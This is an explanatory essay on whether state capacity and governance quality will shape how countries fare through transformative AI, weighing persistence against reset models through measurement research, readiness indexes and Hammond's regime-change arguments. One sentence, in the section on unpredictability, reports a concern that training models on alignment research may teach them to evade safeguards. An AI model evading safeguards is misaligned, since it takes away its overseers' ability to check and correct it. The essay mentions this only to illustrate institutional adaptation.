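# State capacity and governance quality as determinants of how countries fare through transformative AI

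## What state capacity and governance quality are, and how they are measured

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whatever they are. It includes the ability to tax, administer, enforce laws and deliver services. Governance quality is how well those in power use that ability, and it includes the rule of law, control of corruption, accountability and impartial administration. Economists and political scientists have used both ideas for decades to explain why some countries grow rich and stay peaceful while others do not. Countries that now have competent officials, dependable courts and trusted institutions may adopt and regulate advanced AI better and share its gains more widely. But AI may change so much that today's institutions matter little afterwards, which would make spending on them now less attractive. A capable state could also use AI to control its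 own people more thoroughly.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever technique produces the change and however fast it happens. The transition is the period in which such AI spreads and reorders economic and political life.

The key question is how the transition will affect existing differences between countries, and two simple models mark out the range of possible answers. Under the persistence model, those differences last at least in part, so a country that had a good tax authority before the transition still draws some advantage from it afterwards. Evidence from ordinary times gives this model some support. Imam and Temple (2025), in *State Capacity and Growth Regimes*, divided the recent history of 108 developing countries into five-year periods and found that countries seldom moved from one level of state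 capacity to another. Under the reset model, the transition changes so much that earlier differences stop mattering afterwards, however durable they were in calmer times. A good civil service might still help a country get through the upheaval, but it would not leave the country ahead at the end.

A country can fare well or badly in four respects: growth, safety, distribution and political liberty. Growth means higher output and incomes. Safety means avoiding serious accidents, misuse and loss of control over AI systems. Distribution is about who receives the gains, and political liberty is about whether people keep their rights and some say over their government. A country can do well in some of these respects and badly in others. For example, an autocracy might grow quickly and run its AI systems safely while its citizens lose what freedom they had.

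### What state capacity is not

Most definitions of state capacity share a core idea, which Imam and Temple summarise as the ability of a government to achieve its goals. They note that fuller definitions specify particular goals, such as a monopoly on legitimate violence or the provision of public goods. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, take a middle course, tying capacity to four functions that nearly every modern state performs: defence against outside threats, internal order, the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and the raising of revenue. They try to keep the results of policy out of the definition, because a government that leaves a problem alone may be unable to act or may have chosen not to. Including good outcomes in the definition would also make it circular to ask whether capable states produce them.

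In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power, and many later writers rely on his distinction. Infrastructural power is a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. A government can have a lot of one and little of the other. Sweden's tax authority knows nearly everyone's income, but no minister there can jail a newspaper editor at will. A medieval king could have a courtier killed but had only a rough idea of how many subjects he ruled. Hanson and Sigman treat despotic power as a feature of political regimes and exclude it from state capacity. In their usage, state capacity is infrastructural power, whatever rulers use it for.

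State capacity differs from governance quality. China's government can count, tax and police some 1.4 billion people, while its courts answer to the ruling party. Capacity also differs from democracy. Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence, was among the 25 highest scorers on Hanson and Sigman's measure in 2015. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, has competitive elections but weak administration. It scored −0.82 for government effectiveness in 2024, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5 with a world average of 0.05, according to *Vanuatu*, a data page from the website The Global Economy. Imam and Temple found that capacity and democracy had separate effects. High capacity helped developing countries sustain growth and kept collapses in output from deepening, but the benefits of democracy were sometimes larger.

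A capable state need not be a big one. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gives the example of the United States, repeated by Hanson and Sigman, where the government does relatively little for a rich country but makes and enforces laws very effectively in the areas where it acts. Low tax revenue also need not mean that a state is bad at collecting taxes, because once it can collect them well, how much it collects is a political choice.

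National income is the hardest of these to separate from capacity. Peru and Mongolia have almost the same GDP per person, but deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic were 45% above the expected level in Peru and 1.4% above it in Mongolia, according to the Economics Observatory, a British site where economists write for general readers. Geography, age and luck explain some of that gap, so the comparison is only suggestive. Capacity can also decline in a country that stays rich. Britain's score for government effectiveness has fallen by 0.65 since 2005, a larger drop than Afghanistan's.

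### Fiscal, legal and administrative capacity

Economists usually divide state capacity into fiscal capacity, the ability to raise revenue; legal capacity, the ability to enforce contracts and rights; and administrative capacity, the ability to implement policy through competent officials.

Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson did most to bring the first two into economic theory. Economists had generally assumed that any government could tax and support markets if it wanted to. *The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) dropped that assumption and treated capacity as something governments build by investing in it. What a government can do today then depends on what its predecessors invested in. A finance minister cannot levy an income tax next year if nobody has built the registers, trained the inspectors or set up the courts.

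In their model, fiscal and legal capacity are typically complements, meaning that more of one raises the return on the other. Courts that enforce contracts let people trade and borrow more, which raises incomes, and a government that can tax those incomes shares in the increase. It therefore has more reason to improve its courts than a government that cannot tax. Besley and Persson also argue that common interests (external war is the classic case), political stability and inclusive institutions lead rulers to invest in state capacity. A faction that expects to lose office soon to rivals who will use the treasury against it has little reason to build a better treasury.

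The rule of law overlaps with legal capacity, which is the state's ability to make private parties keep their contracts and respect each other's property. The rule of law also requires the state's own officials, police and courts to follow the rules. A government can be good at collecting debts for banks and still ignore a judgment against itself, so the rule of law belongs under governance quality.

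### Three ways of measuring

Researchers can't observe state capacity or governance quality directly, so they have tried asking people what they think of their governments, combining many partial signs of capacity, and recording how governments hire and promote staff.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators are based on opinion. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the December 2025 release, which scores more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024 on six dimensions. Government effectiveness comes closest to state capacity. It covers public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of government announcements. Rule of law, control of corruption, and voice and accountability fall mostly under governance quality. The other two dimensions cover political stability and the quality of regulation for private business.

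The Bank's team collects no data of its own. It takes more than 400 items from 35 sources, of which 14 are surveys of households and firms and 21 are sets of expert ratings from development banks, campaign groups, universities and commercial risk consultancies. It converts every item to a scale from 0 to 1, averages the items within each source, and then treats each source as a noisy reading of something hidden:

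y = α + β(g + ε)

Here y is a source's score for a country, g is the country's true level of governance, ε is the source's error, and α and β convert that source's scale into a common one. A country's estimate starts at the world average and moves towards what the sources report, and it moves further when there are more sources or they are less noisy. Suppose four sources cover a country, each with an error as large as the normal spread of governance between countries. The estimate then moves four fifths of the way from the world average to the average of the country's rescaled scores, with a margin of error of about ±0.73 on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5. With nine such sources, it moves nine tenths of the way and the margin shrinks to about ±0.52. The 2025 revision also converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 0 and 100 represent hypothetical countries with the worst and best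 possible scores from every global source.

Given these margins of error, the 2024 scores could separate only a little over 60% of country pairs with confidence. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 7% of scores clearly rose and about 6% clearly fell. Year-to-year changes will mostly be noise, so they are a poor guide to how governance is responding to AI.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Ideology, expectations and recent events influence perceptions, and the indicators cannot show whether a particular reform worked. Some items now count towards two dimensions, which raises the correlation between those dimensions by construction, so the indicators are poorly suited to separating capacity from governance quality. In 2025 the team also removed 27 political items after reviewing their links to economic development. It dropped the freedom to associate and assemble, among other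 subjects, because research tying it to economic outcomes was thin. Scores with and without the removed items correlate at 0.99, so the removal has little practical effect for now. But the compilers select items for economic relevance, which matters to readers who value political liberty for its own sake.

Hanson and Sigman try to measure state capacity itself. They gathered 21 indicators covering up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015. Some are expert ratings, and others are more objective measures, such as how often a country holds a census, how many police and soldiers it has, and how much of its tax revenue comes from income and how much from trade. The tax mix is informative because a government can tax imports at the port but needs to know what people earn to tax their income. Hanson and Sigman then use a statistical model to estimate the hidden quantity that best accounts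 for all 21 indicators.

In theory, state capacity has three dimensions: extracting revenue, coercion and administration. Hanson and Sigman expected each to support the others. To test whether the three could be separated in the data, they ran their model with one, two and three hidden quantities, and only the version with one settled on consistent answers. They conclude that the three are distinct in concept but closely linked in practice, much as Besley and Persson's theory predicts. The data may instead be too coarse to tell them apart. National averages also hide differences between government functions. The Economics Observatory stresses that these differences are so large that no country has a single level of capacity, and that a country with a good central bank can have very bad schools.

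The resulting scores change slowly. Most countries with high capacity in 1975 also had it in 2015, though Uganda, Bolivia and Rwanda rose considerably and Somalia, Libya and Venezuela fell. One extra point of capacity in 1960, roughly the gap between an average country and one well above average, was associated with 5.3 more years of life expectancy in 2010, after controlling for income in 1960, democracy and the level of taxation.

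The series stops in 2015. Police numbers have almost no relation to the overall score (a correlation of 0.03), so the score probably reflects coercive power less well than administrative competence. It also partly captures governance quality, since ratings of impartial administration and of law and order are among the indicators most closely correlated with it. The score's 0.91 correlation with the World Bank's government effectiveness measure is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two draw on several of the same expert ratings.

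Peter Evans and James Rauch asked only about the structure of bureaucracies. Their 1999 paper, *Bureaucracy and Growth*, used data on 35 developing countries between 1970 and 1990 to test an argument the German sociologist Max Weber had made early in the twentieth century, that capitalism grows best alongside officials whom the state recruits on merit and rewards with predictable careers. Commercial raters asked experts whether a bureaucracy was good, but Evans and Rauch avoided that question because they suspected that the raters, knowing which economies were booming, rated the governments of successful countries too generously. Instead, 126 experts answered ten questions about how much entrance exams counted, whether recruits stayed and moved up, and how pay and prestige compared with the private sector.

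Scores on this "Weberianness scale" correlated at 0.67 with economic growth. With income and schooling in 1965 held constant, each extra point on the scale was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth in GDP per person over the two decades. The relationship shrank by more than half, but remained statistically significant, when the regression treated South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore as a separate group. A companion paper, *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (Rauch and Evans, 1999), found that merit recruitment was the most important feature for a bureaucracy's ratings, ahead of internal promotion and stable careers. It did not establish that competitive pay mattered.

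Agnes Cornell, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell later re-examined whether merit-based bureaucracy raises growth, using data that in some cases go back to 1789. According to Lund University's summary of their paper, earlier comparisons between countries had vastly overstated the link. Any effect on growth may be short-term, and stronger in recent decades.

The survey also concentrates on the agencies with the most power over economic policy, usually led by the finance ministry, and Rauch and Evans warn that these may be "pockets of efficiency" in an otherwise poor administration. It covers only one period and 35 countries, none of them among the most advanced economies of the time.

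### How closely the measures follow income

Hanson and Sigman's scores correlate at 0.79 with the logarithm of GDP per person, so income alone accounts for about 62% of the variation in them. The World Bank's indicators rise with income similarly. Evans and Rauch's scale is the exception. It covers practices that poor countries can also adopt, such as recruiting officials by examination, and it had almost no relation to initial income among the developing countries they studied (a correlation of 0.05). They accept, however, that rich countries as a group have more developed bureaucracies.

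One test suggests that the broader measures capture something beyond income. The economist Alberto Chong and colleagues posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded which came back. Returning a foreigner's misaddressed letter requires an organisation that follows its own rules even when nobody is checking. Hanson and Sigman compared the results with their own capacity scores. At a given level of income, a score one point higher was associated with 21 percentage points more letters returned and a wait about 69 days shorter.

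The overlap between state capacity and income complicates any claim about AI. A finding that capable states adopt AI faster may only reflect faster adoption by rich countries, unless the researcher compares countries with similar incomes. But if capacity helped to make some countries rich, controlling for income also removes part of capacity's effect. Besley and Persson (2014), in *The causes and consequences of development clusters*, observe that income, state capabilities and freedom from political violence tend to occur together. They offer two explanations: the three have common causes, and each strengthens the others. Either would make it hard to separate the effect of capacity from that of income.

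### What the AI readiness indexes contain

A readiness index is a composite score that ranks countries by how prepared they are said to be for AI. Two come up often in policy discussions.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, covers 174 economies and combines four areas: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour-market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. The last area includes how well a country's legal framework can adapt to digital business and whether its governance is strong enough to enforce the rules.

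The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. The first pillar, policy capacity, covers whether a government has a clear plan for AI and commits resources to it. Governance covers the principles and rules that protect people's rights. AI infrastructure covers computing power and usable data, and public sector adoption covers both trying out AI in government and expanding what works. Development and diffusion covers the local AI industry and the supply of skilled people. Resilience covers managing the social, economic and environmental strains of widespread adoption, and new risks to national security.

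Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition measures something much broader, how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, so a change in a country's ranking since 2024 may partly reflect the change in what is measured. Iida and colleagues call their framework normative, meaning that it sets out what they think a government should pay attention to.

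Both indexes therefore include some aspects of governance, so a well-governed country will tend to score well on them regardless of how much AI its people and firms use. Whether the scores predict that use is an empirical question.

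## The view that capable states will do better

Many of the same AI models are now available in rich and poor countries. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), most users of four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, were in developing countries in 2025. A programmer with a good connection can also download an open model and adapt it. If access keeps spreading, countries will differ mainly in what they can do with the technology. People who expect capable states to do better think this ability depends on institutions that countries already have.

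Proponents of this view argue that a country has to meet three requirements to do well through transformative AI. It has to absorb AI, meaning that its firms and public services put it to productive use. It also has to regulate AI well enough to prevent serious harm, and share the gains with people who would otherwise lose out. These tasks are different enough that a state can manage one and fail at another.

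### Absorbing AI

Economists use the term absorptive capacity for the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs before it can put a new technology to productive use. The World Bank calls these complements, because AI is worth more where they are present and often very little without them. The most basic is reliable electricity. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular power and 68% had no consistent internet connection, so even a free AI tutor would not reach many of their pupils. Schooling also matters, and in the same region 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Voice tools partly avoid this problem, but people who cannot read will find it hard to check the answers they get.

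Contract enforcement matters because adopting AI usually means paying now for something that arrives later. A furniture maker who wants AI to manage orders may need a bank loan, a two-year software subscription and a consultant to organize the company's records. If a lawsuit takes six years, the bank will want land as security, the consultant will want cash in advance, and the furniture maker may keep using a paper ledger. Besley and Persson argue that enforceable contracts let people borrow and trade more, which applies to AI as it does to any other investment.

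Competent administration matters because governments run many of the schools and hospitals that could use AI, and hold much of the data that local tools need. In many developing countries, that data sits in PDFs, old computer systems and the memories of staff. Officials also have to choose products, test them and notice when they go wrong. In Nigeria, an AI tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from high-income countries, where medical norms are different. A health ministry with good staff can spot such a problem and demand a better version, while a weak one may keep paying for the unnecessary tests.

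The World Bank report also describes a case from Kenya, where an AI assistant on WhatsApp gave small business owners advice on stock, customers and marketing. It helped only those whose businesses were already doing well, who were better at choosing and applying the advice. People who hold this view expect a similar pattern among countries, although results from small businesses are weak evidence about states.

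### Regulating AI

A regulator has to see what firms are doing, understand it, decide in time and enforce the decision. Even rich countries have trouble seeing what firms are doing. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Nagar and Eaves (2026) mention that US senators from both parties have asked for better federal data on how AI is affecting work. They also warn that the technical information reaching many governments may be months or years out of date. To get better information, Britain set up its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. Few states could staff such a body, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

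Speed is a separate problem. Nagar and Eaves cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human, doubles every seven months. At that pace, a law that takes 28 months to draft and pass comes into force after four doublings, when AI can complete tasks 16 times as long as it could when drafting began.

When a legislature passes no law on a new technology, older laws determine how it is handled. A 2024 study found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or videos of real people) reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. The platforms faced a specific law on copyright but none on privacy. Adopting rules early is not enough if officials apply them poorly, as often happened with the ones China's government adopted against deepfakes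 in 2022.

Many developing countries already have modern privacy and consumer protection laws but lack the resources to enforce them, which is partly why the World Bank advises them to start with voluntary industry standards and existing laws. They can manage some kinds of enforcement. Senegal's data protection commission blocked the use of facial recognition to monitor employees, and the Philippines temporarily blocked the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit content. But blocking a product takes far fewer skilled people than auditing a bank's lending model. A state without the staff for such audits may often have to choose between banning a system and ignoring it.

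### Sharing the gains

Suppose AI raises a country's output while some of its people lose their jobs. To compensate those workers, the government has to find the gains, tax them and identify whom to pay. Many governments collect income tax mainly through payrolls. When a firm replaces staff with software, the money it used to pay in wages becomes higher profits, lower prices or revenue for an AI company abroad, and profits are easier to move or hide than salaries.

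Paying people requires a register of who they are, what they earn and where to send the money. AI does not easily replace such a register. The World Bank reports that in Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data to find poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods.

The argument is weaker for sharing the gains from AI than for absorbing or regulating it. A small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, control the most advanced systems, so even if a poor country has an excellent tax office, most of the profit from its citizens' use of AI may be taxable somewhere else. A government that can share the gains may also choose not to, so sharing them depends on governance quality as well as state capacity, in particular on rulers having to answer to the people who lost their jobs.

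### A call-centre worker in two countries

Call centre work has given many people in developing countries a route into office jobs. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) warn in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that companies in rich countries may automate offshored telemarketing and IT work and bring it home.

So far the figures are mixed. Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, was still growing in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The Philippine figure includes other office and IT work, which may explain part of the difference.

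In a hypothetical case, Ana works in a call centre, answering calls for a foreign airline. When the airline switches to an AI system, the call centre dismisses her and 400 colleagues. Imagine her first in a high-capacity country and then in a low-capacity one with the same average income and labour laws.

Both countries require three months' severance pay. In the high-capacity country, the call centre pays because a labour court would otherwise order it to pay within weeks. In the low-capacity country, the owner closes the company, and Ana's claim joins a queue several years long.

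Ana next applies for unemployment benefit. In the high-capacity country, her employer reported her wages every month, so the benefits office knows what she earned and when her pay stopped, and the first payment arrives in two weeks. In the low-capacity country, her employer never reported employing her. The government has announced a grant for workers displaced by AI, but she can't prove she is one of them.

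She then needs new skills. The high-capacity country's employment office can see which firms are hiring and pays for a course in handling disputed insurance claims, while the low-capacity country offers a certificate that no employer asks for. Real governments find this step hard. The Philippines has promised to train more than 300,000 of its outsourcing workers, about one in six, but an official in its technology department told the trade publication People Matters that the country is "a bit behind".

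When Ana applies for jobs, several employers use the same AI screening tool, which wrongly rejects anyone with a recent gap in employment. Both countries prohibit this. The high-capacity country's regulator investigates after a few complaints and makes the employers fix the tool, while the low-capacity country's regulator has three staff and never investigates.

In the high-capacity country, Ana finds work with a local insurer that has adopted AI and needs people to handle the cases the AI can't settle. In the low-capacity country, there are few such jobs because power cuts and slow courts have kept local firms from adopting much AI. Neither government can tax what the airline saved, but the high-capacity country can pay part of Ana's benefit from taxes on insurers whose profits have risen. The low-capacity country loses the call centre's taxes just as more people need help.

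Small differences at each step compound. If each of the five steps works for 90% of workers, all five work for 59% of them. If each works for 60%, all five work for only 8%. This calculation assumes the steps are independent. In practice, the same unregistered people would tend to miss out at every step, so the difference between the countries would be smaller, though still large.

### Why the gaps would widen

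Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen the differences between countries' institutions. They borrow the idea of a critical juncture, a shock that turns a small difference between institutions into a large one, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death, for example, killed between 30% and 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger, while workers in Western Europe gained bargaining power, and feudalism weakened.

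The example is better evidence for divergence than for the view that capable states will do better. England's parliament also tried to cap wages, in 1351, but could not hold them down for long, and better enforcement would have left English labourers worse off.

Nagar and Eaves give several reasons for expecting AI to have a similar effect. It changes some industries much more than others, so countries with different economies will adapt in different ways. It develops faster than the law, so old legal differences remain while firms adopt it. Access to chips, energy and the internet is also very unequal, and 2.2 billion people are still offline.

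Their fourth reason is that governments disagree about what AI is, whereas in 2020 few disputed that Covid-19 was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates treats AI as a way to industrialise and appointed the world's first AI minister. Britain worries more about large-scale harm, and other governments expect mostly short-term problems such as lost jobs. Each builds institutions to match its beliefs, so a government that underestimates AI may lack the institutions when it needs them. Attention to AI may itself depend on capacity. Abungu and colleagues point out that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already consume much of the focus and resources of governments in the Global South.

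Early adopters may also compound their lead. The World Bank describes how a pool of skilled people attracts firms and investors, who pay for more research and draw in more skilled people. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would still catch up, but much more slowly. At those rates, they would need about 56 years to double their output relative to that of advanced economies, compared with about 25 years without AI. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), UNDP warns that gaps between countries could even grow, because countries start from such uneven positions.

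A widening gap would not prove that institutions caused it. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, also expects poor countries to struggle, but mainly because they own few of the machines that would drive growth. If that is right, a well-run country with little capital could still fall behind.

How far institutions diverge also depends on the path AI takes. Nagar and Eaves expect the most divergence if capabilities grow quickly and stay concentrated in a few countries. If AI improves slowly and spreads widely, governments have time to copy what works elsewhere.

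### Who holds the view, and in what form

Few authors defend every step of the argument. McBride (2025) writes about power between states in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, an article for Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks discussions of AI rivalry dwell on chips, energy, talent and money and neglect the bureaucracy that has to organise them, for example when a country wants to double its power generation. He expects influence to go to states that rebuild their administrations around AI and export the results. By that standard, the United States has the best models but no clear plan for its own bureaucracy, while China already sells its digital government systems abroad. McBride thinks a world that runs on Chinese systems would probably be efficient but also more authoritarian. He says little about how the gains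 from AI would be shared.

Development economists hold a more practical version of this view, in which governance comes before industrial policy. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that governments with high public debt have little room for expensive AI programmes, but can still improve governance and help businesses use existing AI. Similarly, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* describes infrastructure, data, skills, management and institutions as a bigger bottleneck than the technology itself. Better governance may cost less than a data centre, but it may also take much longer to achieve, since Imam and Temple found that developing countries seldom move from one level of state capacity to another.

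Some at the World Bank are more optimistic about that. *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries that are better prepared for AI than expected, and Rwanda is the only low-income country among them. Rwanda's example is ambiguous because its state capacity had already risen considerably by 2015, on Hanson and Sigman's measure, and its readiness for AI may be a result of that.

Abungu and colleagues expect advanced AI to hurt countries in the Global South disproportionately, because many have weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. They doubt that concern about AI in general will be enough, and want people who care about these countries to influence how companies develop the technology.

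These authors also differ in how radical a change they consider. The World Bank declines to predict whether AI will match humans at almost any task and asks how countries can use it to improve people's lives. Abungu and colleagues assume AI that performs economically valuable work at least as well as people. McBride argues that such systems would make societies more complex and bureaucracy more important rather than unnecessary. But in one of his scenarios, Europe and India, perhaps with China, offer the world open-source AI tools that quickly improve many governments. If that happened, a country's present bureaucracy would matter less than his argument suggests.

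## The view that a radical transition erases today's differences

McBride's scenario, in which open-source tools quickly improve many governments, is a mild version of the reset model. In stronger versions, AI changes government so much that a country's present institutions are almost no guide to how it will fare afterwards. The best case for this view has to be assembled from writers who were mostly addressing other questions, such as how charities should plan for AI or what will happen to the American government.

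### Unpredictability

Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) wrote *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* after the charity Anima International asked how transformative AI should affect its work. They advised animal advocates to give almost no weight to effects that would come after AI has transformed the world, unless there is a specific reason to expect those effects to last. They spent about three days on the review and consider its conclusions tentative.

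Their main example is McDonald's promise to buy only cage-free eggs. For it to help hens after the transition, McDonald's must still exist, people must still farm hens, and whoever runs the company must still feel bound by the promise. Companies have already used a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon such promises, and transformative AI would be a much better excuse.

An effect that lasts may also turn harmful. If advocates teach an AI detailed rules for treating hens well, the AI might keep farms going in a world that would otherwise have given them up. Vaintrob and West therefore think unforeseen effects are about as likely to be bad as good, so they count them as zero. For the years before the transformation, they suggest discounting a project's value by some percentage each year. One analysis assumed that companies' promises to a Polish campaign would stay relevant for a median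 of 37 years, and a rough adjustment for AI cuts this to 9.

Vaintrob and West were writing about animal welfare and do not apply their reasoning to state institutions. But a tax office also depends on things that AI could change, such as firms that pay wages and keep accounts. Vaintrob and West offer a discount of 10% a year as a simple rule. At that rate, a civil service reform that took 15 years to mature would have about a one in five chance of still mattering by then.

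Uncertainty alone does not reduce the expected value to zero, though. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the transition makes a country's good courts irrelevant, a 15% chance that they still help and a 5% chance that they do harm. If the help and the harm would each be as large as the courts' present value, the expected value is 10% of that present value. It is zero only if help and harm are equally likely, and anyone who believes that needs a reason too. A default of zero does have the practical advantage of stopping people from inventing reasons why their favourite project will last.

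Institutions are also more likely to pass Vaintrob and West's test than a promise about eggs. Vaintrob and West think that flexible capacity may stay useful before and after the transition, and that parts of American law are unusually likely to survive it. But they worry that a law requiring the US agriculture department to buy surplus farm products could keep animal farms in business after people have stopped eating meat.

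Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, takes a more extreme position and sees only two plausible futures: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) produces a world of digital minds and self-replicating space probes, where today's politics would have no effect. Even if this is right, good governance would still be valuable if AI progress slows down, so its expected value would depend on how likely a slowdown is.

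Unpredictability can also be a reason to invest in institutions. Caleb Watney notes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that AI safety researchers used to want developers to train models on alignment research, so that the models would understand what people wanted. Within two or three years, many had come to think this teaches models to evade safeguards. A government that had made the old advice compulsory would need competent staff to notice the change and fix the rule. Watney has a stake in this argument, since he is building a team at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to strengthen such institutions. He also concedes that governments may have only a few years to learn what would normally take a decade.

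Watney is mostly concerned with getting through the transition, whereas the reset model is about where countries stand afterwards. But if some decisions made during the transition are difficult to reverse, how a country handles it will also affect where it stands afterwards. For example, if a country's skilled negotiators secured it a permanent share of the revenue from AI, the country would be richer for decades, even if AI replaced the negotiators a year later. Vaintrob and West think looking for such "lock-ins" is the most promising research for anyone who wants to affect the world after the transition.

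### Regime change

The economist Samuel Hammond expects technological transitions to bring political ones. He makes this argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works.

Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because directing employees is often cheaper than contracting with outsiders. Governments similarly take on tasks that citizens would find too costly to arrange among themselves. How much a government does, and how it is organised, therefore depends on what it costs to find information, strike bargains, monitor people and enforce rules. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that as railways and the telegraph spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal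 bureaucracy grew.

AI could change these costs much more than the telegraph did. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *The Narrow Path*, Hammond says we should assume by default that institutions will change about as much as the technology does, and probably much faster than they did after the printing press.

Hammond's main historical case is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. Printing was about two centuries old by then, but he notes the war came just as the output of books began to grow rapidly. Cheap print helped religious dissenters find each other and organise against the Church, and it made people more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. Censorship collapsed while Parliament and the king were already disputing who had the right to rule. Within a few years the dispute led to mass violence and the king's execution.

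The history differs slightly from this account. Hammond dates the collapse of censorship to 1643, but it came in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The war also had causes that had little to do with print, such as Charles I's attempts to raise money without Parliament, and Hammond accepts that its immediate causes were complex.

Even if print caused the war, the war did not destroy the state's ability to administer. Parliament introduced an excise tax in 1643 to help pay for its army, and the monarchy kept the tax when it returned in 1660. It also kept some of the officials, including George Downing, who had worked at the Exchequer and as a diplomat under Oliver Cromwell and then helped to reform the Treasury under Charles II. Regime change thus gave the English state better ways of raising money. This fits Hammond's broader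 account, in which the wars that followed the spread of printing left Europe with larger states and professional tax collectors.

Hammond's modern example of a transition that went less well is the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that protesters organised partly online. Tunisia and Libya both lost their rulers in 2011. Tunisia's ministries largely kept working, but Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi had deliberately kept institutions weak, fell into civil war. The persistence model would predict this difference, though two countries are limited evidence.

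Hammond uses ride-hailing as a small-scale example of regime change. Cities used to license taxis partly because passengers had no other way to tell whether a driver was safe or a fare was fair. Apps such as Uber replaced much of this regulation with ratings, tracking and automated pricing. By Hammond's figures, taxis in New York fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and private platforms took over most of what a public commission had governed. He expects a similar change in commercial courts and drug approval.

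But New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission survived the arrival of ride-hailing apps. It licenses Uber and Lyft drivers, and in 2018 it set minimum pay for them, while the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. The apps overturned the old rules very quickly, but an existing agency with inspectors, records and legal powers was able to write new ones.

Hammond thinks bureaucracies designed around what things cost before AI will fail first. Courts, for example, can cope with their caseload partly because suing someone is expensive. If everyone has an AI lawyer, the same judges may face many times more cases. Tax offices would have to deal with AI accountants that make everyone's affairs more complicated, while income moves from wages to capital. Hammond compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops working.

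Competent officials may foresee all this and still be unable to act. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Hammond says that staff at the FDA, the American drug regulator, understand that AI could speed up drug development. But the law dictates much of the approval process, so they can adapt only as fast as Congress does. Companies that don't adapt go bankrupt and others replace them, whereas a country has only one national government. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), Hammond writes that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion is likely to bring regime change or the collapse of states.

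If he is right, a state that scores well today could decline sharply. Hammond describes a possible future in which the American government barely changes while AI keeps improving, and by the 2040s the United States is a failed state, apart from scattered local jurisdictions that flourish to varying degrees.

Other countries do better in the same scenario, partly because of institutions they already have. In the 2030s, high-trust countries with ministerial systems carry out sweeping civil service reforms, while American reforms are held up by the Senate, the courts and disputes with unions. By the 2040s, the most successful open societies have digital governments like Estonia's. Hammond also discussed Estonia as a model for governing with advanced AI in a 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought.

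Hammond's argument therefore supports the view that countries' relative positions would change more than the view that their differences would disappear. Institutions would still affect how countries fare, but the ability to change rules quickly would matter more than it does now. Most measures of state capacity capture how well a government applies its rules, so a country's current score may be a poor guide to how well it would adapt.

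### Obsolescence

Trained officials give a country an advantage because other countries don't have enough of them. Suppose one country has 10,000 skilled tax auditors and another of the same size has 1,000. If each government can then rent AI systems that do the work of 100,000 auditors, the first country's advantage in auditing capacity shrinks from 10 times to about 1.1 times.

Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that AI agents could eventually replace hundreds of thousands of US government employees. Dickens similarly tells animal advocates that they will not need human policy experts if AI knows more about policy than those experts do. AI could also make some government work unnecessary. Hammond asks whether the country will still need a road safety agency if driverless cars end road deaths.

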